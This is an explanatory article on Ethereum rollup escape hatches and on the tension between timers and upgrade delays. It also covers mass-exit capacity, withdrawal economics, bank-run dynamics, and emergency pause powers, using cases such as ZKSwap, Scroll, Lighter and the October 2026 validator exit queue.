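An optimistic rollup needs more care because its latest root could be false. If T is at least as long as the challenge period, that root's challenge period will have ended by the time the hatch opens. With a shorter T, the hatch would have to use an older root and discard more transactions.

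### Finding a token balance

Ether is easy to locate because each account's record includes its ether balance. Other tokens are contracts that store each holder's balance in one of many numbered slots. Two widely used versions of the standard token contract put balances in different slots, so the bridge can't determine which slot to check.

Figueira and colleagues solve this with a resolver, a small Layer 1 contract that calculates which storage slot contains a given user's balance. The user supplies two Merkle proofs. The first proves the token contract's record against the rollup's state root, and that record includes the root of the token's own storage. The second proves the user's slot against that storage root. The bridge gets the slot's location from the resolver, checks both proofs and pays the user. For a collectible token, the resolver finds the slot that names the owner. Default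 resolvers for the common storage layouts would cover most ordinary tokens without any work by their issuers.

A malicious resolver could direct other people's money to its author, so the design restricts who can register one:

- While the rollup is running, a contract can name its own resolver by sending a message to Layer 1. Users can read the resolver's code before they deposit, and they already trust whoever wrote the contract.
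- After the operator fails, the person who deployed a contract can still register a resolver for it. Ethereum derives a contract's address partly from its deployer's address, so the registry can check the claim by repeating the calculation. These late resolvers work only after 2T, which gives users time to inspect them.

The second route exists because developers have little reason to write code for an emergency that will probably never happen. Figueira and colleagues also let the owner of a wallet contract name an account that can escape on the contract's behalf, because the wallet's rollup address may have no owner on Ethereum.

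### A 2 percent share of a Uniswap pool

Uniswap v2 is an exchange in which users trade against a pool of two tokens. Liquidity providers supply the tokens in exchange for pool shares. On the rollup, the tokens belong to the pool's contract, so providers can't escape by proving an ordinary balance. A resolver has to calculate how much of each token a provider is owed.

Suppose a pool contains 1,000 wrapped ether (ether in the form of a standard token) and 4 million units of a dollar token. There are 50,000 pool shares, of which one provider owns 1,000, or 2 percent. The resolver reads six slots in three contracts:

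| What the resolver reads | Where it is stored | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Addresses of the two tokens | The pool, two slots | Wrapped ether and the dollar token |
| The pool's wrapped ether | The wrapped-ether contract | 1,000 |
| The pool's dollars | The dollar-token contract | 4,000,000 |
| Total pool shares | The pool | 50,000 |
| The provider's shares | The pool | 1,000 |

It then applies the rule that Uniswap uses when a provider leaves normally:

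payout = pool's balance × provider's shares ÷ total shares

The provider gets 1,000 × 1,000 ÷ 50,000 = 20 ether and 4,000,000 × 1,000 ÷ 50,000 = 80,000 dollars. She needs nine Merkle proofs, one for each contract's record and one for each slot. People usually wrap ether after it reaches the rollup, so the bridge may hold no wrapped ether and would probably pay her in plain ether. The bridge then stores a nullifier so that she can't claim the same share again.

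It is less clear how this resolver would get into the registry. The published Uniswap v2 pool code has no function for naming a resolver, so existing pools cannot use the first route. Pools also fail the deployer check, because another contract, called a factory, deploys them. Figueira and colleagues leave factories for future work. To cover Uniswap v2, a rollup would have to provide a default resolver, as the design already does for common tokens.

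Other applications are harder. A provider who has deposited her pool shares in a second contract to earn rewards needs a resolver for that contract too. In a lending market, the tokens that lenders deposited may be in borrowers' accounts, and a borrower could withdraw them through the escape hatch. A fair resolver would then have to give the lenders the borrower's collateral and stop the borrower from claiming it. IPTF reports that most protocols have no resolver and treats positions in them as effectively impossible to withdraw through the escape hatch.

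Tokens that exist only on the rollup pose a different problem because the bridge holds nothing to release. A resolver could create new tokens on Ethereum, but Figueira and colleagues warn that this could produce several competing copies.

### Why one escape ends the old chain

Once anyone has used the escape hatch, the rollup can't resume from where it stopped. In the Uniswap example, the bridge has paid out 20 ether and 80,000 dollars, but the rollup's records still show the pool with all its tokens and the provider with all her shares. If the chain restarted, she could withdraw the same money again by the ordinary route, and the bridge would run out of funds before everyone had left.

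The operator could restart a corrected version of the chain with the escaped money deducted. IPTF assumes something like this when it says the operator must account for forced exits on resuming. This is manageable for simple balances but much harder for contracts, whose internal totals depend on one another. Someone would have to reduce the pool's reserves, its total shares and the provider's shares consistently, then do the same for any contract that had used the pool's price. Figueira and colleagues think such a restart would probably be undesirable.

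The hatch therefore lets a user with a few dollars shut down a rollup that holds billions once T has passed, even if the operator is an hour from repairing it. If Base had had such a hatch with T set to one day, any of its users could have ended the chain during the May halt.

### Setting T against the upgrade delay

A long T keeps a temporary fault from closing the chain, but it also gives administrators time to replace the contracts, including the hatch. How much this matters depends on whether T is longer or shorter than the upgrade delay, D.

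Suppose the proposer publishes its last root on day 0, and the administrators announce an upgrade the same day. The hatch opens on day T, and the upgrade takes effect on day D.

| D | T | Which comes first | Time to escape under the old contracts | Can the upgrade repair the chain in time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 days | Upgrade, at once | None | Yes |
| 2 days | 7 days | Upgrade, on day 2 | None | Yes |
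| 10 days | 7 days | Hatch, on day 7 | 3 days | Only if nobody escapes |
| 30 days | 7 days | Hatch, on day 7 | 23 days | Only if nobody escapes |

If T is shorter than D, users can leave before a hostile upgrade, but an honest repair may arrive too late to save the chain. If T is longer than D, the operator can repair the fault before anyone escapes, but a hostile administrator could also remove the hatch first. Figueira and colleagues reverse these cases, apparently by mistake, writing that a T shorter than D may force users onto the new contracts and that a longer one may prevent a repair.

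A hostile operator can also choose when to stop. It could announce the upgrade first and keep publishing roots until fewer than T days remain, so that the hatch would open only after the upgrade. A user is safe only if she starts to leave in the first D − T days. During that time, either the proposer is still publishing and she can withdraw normally, or it has stopped early enough for the hatch to open before the upgrade. This is the exit window again:

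exit window = D − T

If D is 10 days and T is 7, she has three days to exit. A rollup that relied on this hatch would need an upgrade delay of 14 days to give users the seven days that L2BEAT requires at Stage 1.

As long as honest and hostile repairs face the same delay, no value of T leaves time for the honest ones while ruling out the hostile ones. Exempting a Security Council from the delay, as Stage 1 allows, helps only users who trust the council.

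Letting anyone propose a new state avoids some of the conflict, because a new proposer doesn't harm the chain and the wait before allowing one can be short. A rollup could use both remedies, opening proposing to anyone after a few days without a new state and allowing direct withdrawal only after several weeks. Direct withdrawal would then matter mainly if the proof system had failed and nobody had repaired it.

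### Hatches in service

Two older systems trigger direct withdrawals in different ways. zkSync Lite, an early payment rollup from the developers of ZKsync, has an exodus mode in which users prove their balances against the last verified state. Figueira and colleagues use it as their example of a direct hatch, and say that such hatches often impose a wait of 7 to 14 days. In StarkEx, the StarkWare software that ran dYdX's trading rollup, a user files a withdrawal request on Ethereum. If the operator ignores it past a deadline, the user can have the contract frozen, and everyone can then withdraw from the last state. This works even if the operator keeps publishing roots but refuses one customer, whereas a timer based on the operator's silence does not.

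Lighter, a rollup for trading futures, calls its escape hatch desert mode. Users have to submit a zero-knowledge proof of their balance, and the circuit, the program that defines a valid proof, was not public until April 2026. Before then, users could read the exit function on Ethereum but could not have built a proof without the team's help, so the hatch would not have worked if the team had disappeared.

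After Lighter published the source code, L2BEAT rebuilt the circuits and found that they matched the verifier contract on Ethereum, according to COINTURK, a Turkish news site. Users can now run a script to rebuild the circuits and generate proofs on their own computers. The match shows that the contract checks proofs against the published circuits, but it doesn't rule out a bug in their source code.

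Scroll's enforced batch mode lets anyone propose batches. According to L2BEAT's *Scroll*, the mode opens if the rollup has not finalised any batch for seven days, or if a message sent from Ethereum has waited longer than seven days. The second trigger covers a proposer who keeps publishing but leaves out forced transactions. A volunteer then collects transactions and generates a validity proof. Scroll explains that the volunteer submits and finalises one batch in a single step.

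Scroll's administrators can remove all of this without notice. On 1 June 2026, Scroll replaced its independent Security Council, which needed nine of twelve signatures, with a team wallet that needs three of four. L2BEAT lowered Scroll to Stage 0. According to an earlier version of L2BEAT's page, the council could change the settings that open enforced batch mode, and Scroll transferred the council's roles to the team wallet. L2BEAT still gives Scroll a proposer rating of "Self propose" because it rates that risk separately from upgrades. In terms of the table above, Scroll has T = 7 days and D = 0.

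### When the hatch is the way in

ZKSwap, a small exchange rollup, had an exodus mode, and on 9 July 2025 a thief used it to take about $5 million. Blockaid's *How ZKSWap’s $5M Exploit Could’ve Been Prevented with Onchain Monitoring*, a security company's analysis, reconstructs the theft:

1. ZKSwap verified its last state on 2 February 2025. Nobody opened the hatch for the next five months.
2. On 9 July the attacker called the function that checks for a long silence, and the bridge entered exodus mode.
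3. The attacker submitted claims to balances that did not exist, with made-up data in place of proofs. The function that should have checked them began with an instruction to return "true", so it accepted everything. The real check was on the lines below, which never ran.
4. The nullifier was also faulty and did not stop repeated claims. The attacker submitted claims for 15 tokens.
5. The attacker then withdrew the credited balances through the bridge's normal payout function.

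Almost 13 minutes passed between the deployment of the attacker's contract and the first withdrawal. Blockaid, which sells automatic alarms, argues that one could have stopped the theft in that time. The timestamps support its claim that someone could have intervened. But intervening would have required someone who could close the exit, and the hatch exists so that users don't depend on such a party.

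The missing check had no effect while the rollup was running, because ordinary withdrawals did not use that function. Anyone reading the source quickly might also have mistaken the unused lines for a working check. Verichains' *Audit the Deployment, Not Just the Code*, a second analysis of the theft, recommends checking what was deployed as well as the source code.

On 3 November 2026, Scroll's bug bounty, which pays people who disclose flaws privately, received a report of a flaw in the verifier, the contract that checks validity proofs on Ethereum. EconoTimes' *Scroll Says 748 Finalizations During Vulnerability Period Used Regular Proofs* (2026) explains that an attacker could have reused a valid proof with different public inputs, the values that specify what is being proved. The verifier would then have accepted an arbitrary state root, including one that assigned the bridge's assets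 to the attacker.

While Scroll was running normally, only an approved prover could submit proofs. If nothing had been finalised for seven days, enforced batch mode would have let anyone submit one. Scroll said the mode never opened and all 748 batch finalisations during the vulnerable period used regular proofs. It registered a repaired verifier on 10 November, a week after the vulnerability was reported. If the provers had failed on the day of that report, enforced batch mode would have opened around the time the repaired verifier was registered.

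After an emergency upgrade in April 2025, Scroll reported that a serious bug in its proof software could not be meaningfully exploited because the sequencer and provers were not open to the public. A flaw can go unnoticed for years when only approved provers can take part, and the escape hatch removes the protection of that restriction during an outage, when the team is already under pressure. Scroll planned to require more than one independent kind of proof, and Base adopted a version of that idea in the upgrade that preceded its May halt.

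Reviewing the hatch once does not keep it safe, because the contracts around it change. L2BEAT counted nine critical changes a year across the 56 Scroll contracts it considers critical. A careful review can also miss effects outside the contracts. Trail of Bits' *Scroll Feynman Upgrade Smart Contract Changes* (2025) found that malicious use of the single-step batch function could break the services that index Scroll's transactions. This is a low-severity problem for the bridge, but it could make it harder for users to look up their balances in an emergency.

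Escape hatches are also difficult to test. A direct hatch like Figueira and colleagues' can't be rehearsed on the live chain, because the first real escape would end it. Developers can test the hatch on a copy. That would have exposed ZKSwap's missing check, because a single false claim would have succeeded. It is less likely to reveal a flaw like Scroll's, which only appears when someone deliberately reuses a proof.

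### When the data or the proof is missing

Even a correct hatch pays only users who can build a proof, and that depends on where the rollup keeps its data. IPTF compares the options:

| Where the data is | What the user relies on | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent storage on Ethereum | Ethereum | It doesn't, but it is expensive |
| Blobs on Ethereum | Someone saving a copy within about 18 days | Ethereum deletes the data and nobody has a copy |
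| Another data network | That network staying online and honest | It goes offline or withholds the data |
| A committee | An honest majority of its members | The committee refuses, and funds freeze |
| The user's own device | The user | She loses the data and the money |

A longer T leaves less time to retrieve the newest blobs. They stay on Ethereum for about 11 days after the hatch opens if T is seven days, but only about four days if T is 14. Recent data alone is also not enough to build a Merkle proof, because the hashes next to a user's record depend on every other account, including those that last changed years ago. The user therefore needs a node that has followed the rollup from the start, or a saved copy of its full state. If only the failed company has either, she can't prove her balance, even though the root still includes it.

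Relying on a committee to hold the data is weaker because its members may be the same people who could freeze the rollup. In these systems, known as validiums, an escape hatch protects users if the proposer disappears but not if the committee withholds the data.

Exiting takes more steps in systems that hide balances from the public. IPTF lists five that can each block an exit: getting the raw data, decoding it, reconstructing the state, generating the proof and submitting it to Ethereum. The user also needs secret keys that only she has. Computing power is rarely the obstacle, since generating a proof takes about 0.5 to 3 seconds on an ordinary computer, or 20 to 30 seconds in a web browser. Incompatible software is a more serious obstacle. If her prover produces proofs in a format that the Ethereum contract no longer accepts, her money stays frozen until administrators intervene.

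IPTF estimates that submitting such a proof uses about 300,000 gas, roughly as much as a forced withdrawal on the OP Stack, so at crisis prices it too would cost more than the $100 the user in the running example wants to recover. Some rollups also use hash functions that are efficient inside zero-knowledge proofs but need a lot of gas to compute in an Ethereum contract, which can raise the cost. Figueira and colleagues suggest checking those hashes off chain and submitting one short proof of the result.

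### Who has escaped

There is no well-documented case of ordinary users withdrawing their money through an escape hatch after an operator failed. The ZKSwap theft appears to be the only recorded opening of a hatch, and the thief withdrew money without having any in the rollup. Proposers that stopped have usually resumed within hours or days, well before a seven-day timer would expire, so the lack of use is weak evidence of whether the hatches work.

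Users may also fail to leave when they can. Bartek Kiepuszewski, a co-founder of L2BEAT, said in *Real state of L2s* that when dYdX's rollup went down, the team warned users but many did not exit. He used the case to argue that rollups need working proof systems, because without one there can be no new proposer and users cannot withdraw directly. But the people who ignored that warning would have been even less likely to find a node, request Merkle proofs and call a contract by hand.

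In Figueira and colleagues' design, the bridge pays out only the caller's balance, so each user has to call the hatch themselves and a volunteer can't withdraw for anyone else. With open proposing, one volunteer who publishes a correct root restores withdrawals for every user of the rollup, including those who did not know it had stopped.

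## What happens when many users leave at once

A user who leaves a rollup alone needs space for one or two transactions on Ethereum. When a hostile upgrade is coming, all users have reason to leave by the same date, so they need space in the same blocks.

### Plasma, where everyone had to leave in time

Ethereum's developers ran into this problem before rollups existed. In August 2017 Joseph Poon and Vitalik Buterin proposed Plasma, a Layer 2 design in which an operator processed transactions and posted only a short commitment to each block on Ethereum. The transaction data stayed off chain. Qureshi and Ramachandran, in *The Life and Death of Plasma* (2020), describe what users had to do in an early version if the operator withheld that data:

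1. Each user submitted her own exit on Ethereum, based on the last valid state.
2. For up to a week, anyone could challenge an exit by proving that it was false.
3. The contract then paid the exits in order, starting with the money that had gone longest without moving.

Plasma's exit queue placed an operator who had just created false coins behind honest users. But it protected only users who joined the queue before the deadline, and the operator could take the money of anyone who missed it. In the worst case, users had to post the chain's entire state on Ethereum within one challenge period, and that state could be far too large for Ethereum's blocks to hold in that time. Developers called this the mass exit problem.

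A 2018 redesign, Plasma Cash, made each coin distinct, so users had to watch only their own coins. But they had to come online at least once every two weeks and store each coin's full history. Cryptographers later proved that in every version of Plasma, either an attacker can force a mass exit or a user who wants to leave may have to post a large amount of data quickly.

Applications made exits even harder. *Exit games for EVM validiums* (2023) points out that Plasma needs everything on the chain to have an owner who watches it and withdraws it if the operator misbehaves, but a Uniswap pool has no single owner. Balances in Ethereum-style contracts can also depend on one another in any combination. In the extreme case, a single user would have to publish the whole state to leave, at a cost of many millions of dollars.

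Rollups replaced Plasma largely because they post their transaction data on Ethereum. The operator can no longer hide the data, so users don't have to leave because it is missing, and someone else can rebuild the state. Qureshi's investment fund owned stakes in two rollup companies, which is a reason for some caution about his history, but the limit on Ethereum's block space doesn't depend on his account. Rollup users can still all need to leave at once if the administrators schedule a change they can't accept.

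### How many can leave in a week or a month

Lehman estimated the cost of such an exit from assumptions in a post by Buterin. Each withdrawal uses 120,000 gas on Ethereum, gas costs 100 gwei, ether is worth $2,500 and a block holds 36 million gas. One withdrawal then costs

120,000 × 100 gwei = 0.012 ether = $30

A block with a limit of 36,000,000 gas has room for 300 withdrawals at 120,000 gas each. At 7,200 blocks a day, that allows 2.16 million withdrawals daily if the blocks contain nothing else. Lehman assumed 3 million users with ten assets each, who would need 30 million withdrawals. They would pay $900 million in fees and take about 14 days to leave. About half of them could leave within a seven-day exit window, while a 30-day window would be about twice as long as necessary.

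Ethereum's limit has since risen to 60 million gas per block, in place since November 2025 according to BTC-ECHO's German market report *Ethereum-Gebühren brechen ein*. That cuts the 14 days to just over eight. However, blocks can't stay full for long. Whenever a block is more than half full, Ethereum raises the base fee, the minimum price of gas, by up to 12.5 percent for the next one. These increases compound until enough people stop bidding, so over days the blocks average about half their limit. Withdrawals also have to outbid other transactions for that space. Ethereum averaged 2.17 million transactions a day from January to October, according to iProUP's *Ethereum bate récord de operaciones, pero sus ingresos por tarifas se desploman* (2026).

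| Gas limit | Part of the limit that withdrawals fill | Withdrawals a day | Time for 30 million | Out after 7 days | Out after 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 million | All | 2.16 million | 14 days | 50% | 100% |
| 60 million | All | 3.6 million | 8 days | 84% | 100% |
| 60 million | Half, with no other traffic | 1.8 million | 17 days | 42% | 100% |
| 60 million | A quarter, with other traffic | 0.9 million | 33 days | 21% | 90% |

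The last two rows are more realistic than the first two. A seven-day window is too short in all four cases, and a 30-day window is slightly too short in the worst case.

Two of Lehman's inputs could be far off, one too high and the other too low. Ten assets per user looks high. With two each, the time in the third row falls from 17 days to a little over three, so a week is enough. But 120,000 gas per withdrawal is low for a user whom the sequencer refuses to serve, since the forced route on the OP Stack takes at least 300,000 in total. At that figure, 30 million withdrawals would take about 42 days even without competing traffic.

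Raising the gas limit further may help less than it seems, because a bridge has to record each withdrawal it pays, and Ethereum's next upgrade, Glamsterdam, includes a change that sharply raises the gas cost of creating new state. Writing to a new storage slot uses 22,100 gas, according to CoinLab's *Ethereum gas fees explained*. The Block's *Ethereum devs schedule Glamsterdam upgrade for Hoodi testnet on Dec. 15* (2026) reported that developers had agreed to ship the change but had not set a date for the main network.

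### The smallest balance worth taking out

Leaving makes sense only if the balance is worth more than the fee:

smallest balance = gas used × gas price × price of ether

CoinLab sampled blocks on 26 November 2026 and found a median gas price of 0.062 gwei, with ether at about $1,700. At that ether price, the smallest balance worth withdrawing is:

| Gas price | One withdrawal (120,000 gas) | The full forced route (300,000 gas) |
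|---|---|---|
| 0.062 gwei | 1.3 cents | 3.2 cents |
| 1 gwei | $0.20 | $0.51 |
| 10 gwei | $2.04 | $5.10 |
| 100 gwei | $20.40 | $51 |

On a quiet day, almost anyone can afford to leave. During a mass exit, the price could reach the bottom row within minutes, because 63 full blocks in a row, which take less than 13 minutes, multiply the base fee by 1,600. Fees also swing without a mass exit. BTC-ECHO reported that daily fees jumped to $6.58 million on 29 October with hardly more transactions than usual. EconoTimes' *Ethereum Mainnet Revenue Falls 88% Over Four Weeks to About $1.51 Million* (2026) reports that a week's revenue at the end of November was about an eighth of its level four weeks earlier.

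The gas price depends on the balances of the people trying to leave. Suppose 30 million balances compete for the 12.6 million withdrawals that fit into seven days (third row of the first table). The fee rises until the owners of the 17.4 million smallest balances give up. If the smallest balances still worth withdrawing are $5, the gas price settles near 25 gwei, and if they are $50, it settles near 250 gwei. A short window therefore shuts out the smallest holders first, even if gas was cheap before the announcement.

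A user who isn't sure the upgrade is hostile needs a larger balance to justify the fee. If she thinks she has a one in ten chance of losing everything, a $20 fee is worth paying only if her balance is above $200.

Lehman thinks this makes extortion possible. An attacker who controls the upgrade key pays one small fee to schedule a hostile change, while users collectively pay hundreds of millions to escape it. The attacker could demand slightly less than the exit would cost them in return for leaving their money alone. The threat is weaker than Lehman's total suggests, because a user who leaves before the others pays about a cent. It depends on many users leaving at once, since the more people refuse to pay the attacker, the more each of them has to spend on leaving.

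### What cannot leave

Some assets on a rollup couldn't be withdrawn even if Ethereum had unlimited room. The simplest example is a token issued only on the rollup, for which the bridge holds nothing. Lehman points out that copying the token to Ethereum wouldn't solve this, because its value depends on more than a list of balances. Its code may refer to other contracts on the rollup, and the same addresses on Ethereum may be empty or belong to something unrelated. Everyone who uses the token also has to accept the same replacement. A lending market, for example, can't swap its collateral for a new version unless its borrowers and lenders agree.

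Buterin's answer is to issue tokens on Ethereum and bridge them to the rollup, so that the bridge always holds the original. Hayden Adams, who created Uniswap, replied that most tokens will start on rollups because issuing them on Ethereum is expensive. Both could be right, in which case most tokens will be issued on rollups to save money and won't be able to leave them.

A contract's own rules may lock the money inside it. Lehman gives the example of a contract that releases tokens once a week. A holder may have to wait up to a week, which leaves about 23 days of a 30-day window. With quarterly releases, the holder may have no window at all. Perpetual futures, which are bets on a price with no expiry date, are harder still to handle. Traders have to add money or lose their position as the price moves, so nobody can reconstruct afterwards who would have owned what. Pooled funds need a resolver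 to divide them up, and most applications don't have one.

Other assets can leave, but lose their value if everyone leaves. Suppose a rollup-only token trades in a pool containing 1,000 ether and a million tokens. Ignoring fees, someone who sells t tokens into a pool of E ether and T tokens receives

E × t ÷ (T + t) ether

Ten holders each sell 100,000 tokens, one after another, for ether that they can withdraw. The first receives 90.9 ether and the tenth receives 26.3. The bridge will release all of this ether, but it has no influence on the price each holder gets for their tokens.

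Lehman concludes that users need a rollup nobody can forcibly change, rather than a longer exit window. One way to build it is to make the Layer 1 contracts permanent and launch each new version as a separate rollup that users can choose to move to. This removes the deadline to exit, so tokens and loans can stay where they are, but nobody can fix a bug in the old bridge.

### When it pays to run

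In a bank run, depositors withdraw because they expect others to withdraw. The bank has lent out most of their money, so it pays the first in full and may have nothing for the last. A rumour is enough to start a run, because anyone who waits to find out whether it is true gets a worse place in the queue.

A bridge that holds one ether for every ether on the rollup can pay every user in full, so nobody gains by leaving first. This holds only while the reserve is complete and there is time for everyone to withdraw. If a thief takes $10 million from a $100 million reserve, the bridge pays the first $90 million of claims in full and the last $10 million not at all. Late users can also go unpaid if a hostile upgrade takes effect before the blocks can fit everyone's withdrawals, even if the reserve is complete.

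Low fees make it easy to act on a rumour. If a user with $100 can leave for 1.3 cents and doesn't mind the inconvenience, she has reason to go when she sees a one-in-8,000 chance of ending up unpaid. At a fee of $20, the chance would have to be about one in five. The fee therefore hardly deters the first people to leave, but as it rises it slows those behind them, starting with the poorest.

A lending pool on the rollup is much closer to a bank. Suppose lenders have deposited $100 million of ether and borrowers have taken $80 million of it. Lenders can immediately withdraw only the remaining $20 million. The bridge still has ether for every claim, but $80 million of those claims now belong to the borrowers or to whoever they paid. Lending contracts usually raise interest rates as idle money runs out, which pushes borrowers to repay, so in normal times the remaining lenders wait a little longer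 and lose nothing. If an upgrade is due in a week, they may not have time to wait. If $5 million of the loans go bad while the pool keeps paying lenders at face value, the loss falls entirely on whoever holds the last $5 million of deposits.

How borrowers behave depends on what they pledged. Suppose a borrower has taken out $80 of ether against $100 of a rollup-only token. When the hostile upgrade appears, she can withdraw the ether through the bridge and abandon the token, which she expects to be worth less than $80 soon. Her lenders are left with the token. If she had pledged $100 of a dollar token that the bridge will release, she would do better to repay the loan and withdraw her collateral, and her repayment would let a lender withdraw too. A pool that accepts only collateral that can be withdrawn from the rollup is therefore less exposed to a run.

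Exchange pools like Uniswap's pay each provider a proportional share of the pool's contents, so those who leave first don't take anything from those who stay. The risk of staying is that the token's price falls. In the example of the ten sellers, a provider with 2 percent of the pool could have left beforehand with assets worth 40 ether. After the sales, her share is worth 20 ether, half of it in the token being sold.

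### Ethereum's own exit queue in October 2026

Ethereum limits how fast its validators can leave, and in October 2026 one company's precaution showed how this affects everyone else. Validators deposit ether that they forfeit if they cheat. Basis Desk's *Ethereum Validator Queues & EIP-7251 Churn Limits Explained* (2026) notes that the limit protects the network's consensus. Without it, a group could attack the network and withdraw its deposits immediately, risking nothing. At most 256 ether can leave every 6.4 minutes, or 57,600 a day.

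At the end of September, the wallet company MetaMask discovered a security incident in its validator operations. Protos' *MetaMask unstakes $1.4B of ETH after validator rewards stolen* reported that MetaMask began withdrawing 17,000 validators with more than 523,000 ether. The visible theft was under $1,000 in rewards, and MetaMask said wallets faced no immediate threat. At 57,600 ether a day, those withdrawals alone needed nine days.

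Thompson (2026), in *Ethereum's $2B Validator Exit Queue Tests Staking Liquidity*, reports a queue of about 166,000 ether on 29 September and 851,000 on 2 October. At the daily exit limit, those queues imply waits of about three days and almost 15 days. By 5 October the queue was down to 786,275 ether, with a wait of 13 days and 16 hours, according to the Turkish news report *Ethereum'da çıkış kuyruğu uzadı*. Users then wait longer for the payout, because Ethereum works through the accounts in turn. HeadTopics' *Ethereum Staking Metrics Signal Bullish Shift as Entry Queue Surpasses Exit Queue* reports that this adds 7.1 days. It gives a lower peak for the queue, around 550,000 ether, but likewise reports that the queue was almost empty by the end of the month.

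No one lost their deposit because of the queue, and this was not a run. Lido, which had placed some of its users' ether with MetaMask's validators, expected that ether to return to staking within about 45 days. Still, when one participant withdraws as a precaution, a queue can make people with no connection to it wait two weeks. Under the exit limit, it would take more than two years for all 44.2 million ether staked in late October to leave. A draft described in EconoTimes' *Ethereum Proposal Expands Validator Exits, Keeps 256 ETH Activation Cap* (2026) would let exit capacity grow with the total stake.

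A withdrawal queue on a rollup's bridge would spread withdrawals out, and some bridges limit their rate of withdrawal to contain thefts. Ethereum's queue works for its validators because they face no deadline. On a rollup facing a hostile upgrade, a queue longer than the exit window traps the users at the end of it, unless the upgrade has to wait for the queue to empty. A first-come queue also rewards people for joining at the first rumour. The bridge could instead collect requests for a day and pay everyone the same fraction of what they requested, which removes that reward but makes each user pay several fees to withdraw all their money.

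### Batches and people who pay in advance

Users can save gas by leaving together. In CoinLab's sample, a transfer of one of the two main dollar tokens used a median of 45,148 gas, of which 21,000 is the fixed charge for any transaction. A batch incurs that charge once and can share a single proof, leaving roughly 24,000 gas per user for the transfer itself. That would be a fifth of Lehman's 120,000, and at that rate 30 million withdrawals would fit into three or four days at half-full blocks. The estimate is a minimum because it excludes the gas the bridge uses to record who has been paid. Someone also has to build the batch, pay for it up front and recover the money from users who may have a few dollars each, and the bridge has to support batches before the emergency begins.

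The other way to ease the crowding is to sell claims to liquidity providers, which Qureshi and Ramachandran had described by 2020. *Crossroads* (2026), a design for holding assets from several blockchains in one system, uses this method because its withdrawals to each chain come from one address that a committee signs for, so the system can process only one at a time. To avoid the wait, a user locks the amount she wants plus a small reward in a contract. Any outside party, called a filler, can then send her the money from its own address, and many fillers can do this in parallel.

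On a rollup, a filler can take over many users' balances and make one large withdrawal. Each user then needs only an ordinary payment on Ethereum, which for ether takes 21,000 gas. The limit is the filler's capital, since each dollar is tied up until the bridge pays:

amount advanced per day = capital ÷ days until the bridge pays

With a seven-day challenge period, fillers with $100 million can advance about $14 million a day. At that rate, they would need 210 days to cover the withdrawal of everything in a $3 billion bridge, the size of Blast's. With a one-day challenge period, they would need 30 days.

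Fillers also charge for the risk that the bridge won't pay. If they think there is a 5 percent chance of that, they need a fee of at least 5 percent on top of the cost of their capital. In ordinary weeks the risk is tiny and competition keeps the fee low. But if an upgrade is due in two days and the bridge pays in seven, payment will depend on the new code, so fillers may refuse to buy the claim at any price.

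## Emergency pauses and security councils that can close the exit

A filler who buys a pending withdrawal takes the risk that someone will stop the bridge before it pays, which is possible on most rollups. Teams that let users leave without permission usually also give a company or a committee the power to pause the bridge or replace its code, because a bug could let a thief withdraw funds from it.

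OP Mainnet needed such a power soon after it opened its challenge system to everyone on 10 June 2024. On 16 August, according to L2BEAT, bugs in that system led its foundation to fall back on state roots that the foundation proposed itself. Without that power, the bridge might have kept relying on the faulty system while a repair waited out a timelock.

### Pausing, upgrading and halting

Someone with emergency powers can stop withdrawals in three ways:

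| Power | What stops | What can keep working | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pausing the bridge | Payouts to everyone | Trading on the rollup, and forced transactions if the pause does not cover them | Someone lifts the pause, or it expires |
| Upgrading at once | Whatever the new code refuses | Everything else | Another upgrade |
| Halting the sequencer | New transactions on the rollup | Payouts on Ethereum for withdrawals that a state root already covers | The operator restarts, or the forced-inclusion deadline passes |

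A pause can switch off only the functions that developers chose in advance. An instant upgrade has no such limit, so it can block three addresses, as Blast's did, or transfer one user's money to another. ZKsync's software could block particular users without an upgrade. L2BEAT found that a chain's administrator could install a filter that rejected transactions by sender, recipient, amount or content, and only a large majority of the council or a token vote could remove it.

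Linea's operator halted the rollup in June 2024 after an attack on Velocore, an exchange running on it. Such a halt keeps a thief from selling stolen tokens or sending them to the bridge. To halt the rollup, the operator stops its own computers, so no contract sets how many signatures a halt needs or when it must end.

Base chains can halt too. In October 2022 an attacker used a flaw in a bridge to obtain extra BNB, the currency of Binance Smart Chain, and the chain's validators were asked to suspend it. Fortune's *binance smart chain halts after exploit* (2022) gives an early estimate of $100 million to $110 million stolen, with about $7 million of that frozen. During the halt, users had no other chain through which to reach their funds, whereas users of a halted rollup can still call its contracts on Ethereum.

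### How many people it takes to keep a pause in place

L2BEAT's Stage 1 principle is that, barring bugs, compromising at least 75 percent of the Security Council should be the only way to block withdrawals indefinitely. A pause can break this rule even if the council has the power to lift it. Suppose a company can pause a bridge whose council, like OP Mainnet's, needs 10 of its 13 members to act. An attacker who controls the company could keep the pause in place by bribing four members, because the other nine could not lift it.

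One solution is to let a small group lift the pause. If a council has n members and any m of them can lift it, an attacker has to leave fewer than m honest members, and so needs to control

n − m + 1 members

If any 4 of the council's 13 members can lift a pause (m = 4), it continues only if at least 10 members, or 77 percent, decline to lift it. Letting the same number of members who can block a council decision also lift a pause therefore restores the 75 percent rule.

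The other solution is for the pause to expire, with a cooldown before anyone outside the council can pause again. L2BEAT notes that a pause lasting a million years would technically be temporary, so this approach needs a maximum length. It also needs a minimum cooldown. If a pause can last E days and the cooldown is C days, a hostile party can keep withdrawals closed for a share of the time equal to

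E ÷ (E + C)

Repeated seven-day pauses with a 21-day cooldown between them could block withdrawals for a quarter of the time. Without a cooldown, they could block withdrawals all the time, so a pause's expiry does not by itself guarantee that users can exit.

When L2BEAT announced the principle, it gave existing projects six months to comply. In discussing edge cases, it did not settle on a maximum pause length and considered whether deposit and withdrawal pauses need different limits.

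### Six months on OP Mainnet, no limit on Scroll

L2BEAT used two rollups as test cases. On chains that follow the standard OP Stack design, a guardian can pause withdrawals. The Security Council is the guardian for the group of chains that includes OP Mainnet, and it can delegate the power to pause to a deputy who can act faster. A pause expires after three months, and nobody can pause again until the guardian resets the mechanism. But a pause can apply to either the whole group or a single chain, so a hostile deputy could use one after the other to block a chain's withdrawals for six months.

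| | Standard OP Stack design | Scroll, as L2BEAT described it |
|---|---|---|
| Who can pause | The council, or a deputy it can dismiss | A party outside the council |
| Longest pause without council action | 3 months, or 6 if two are chained | No limit |
| Withdrawals | Stop | Stop |
| Forced transactions | Still open | Stop |

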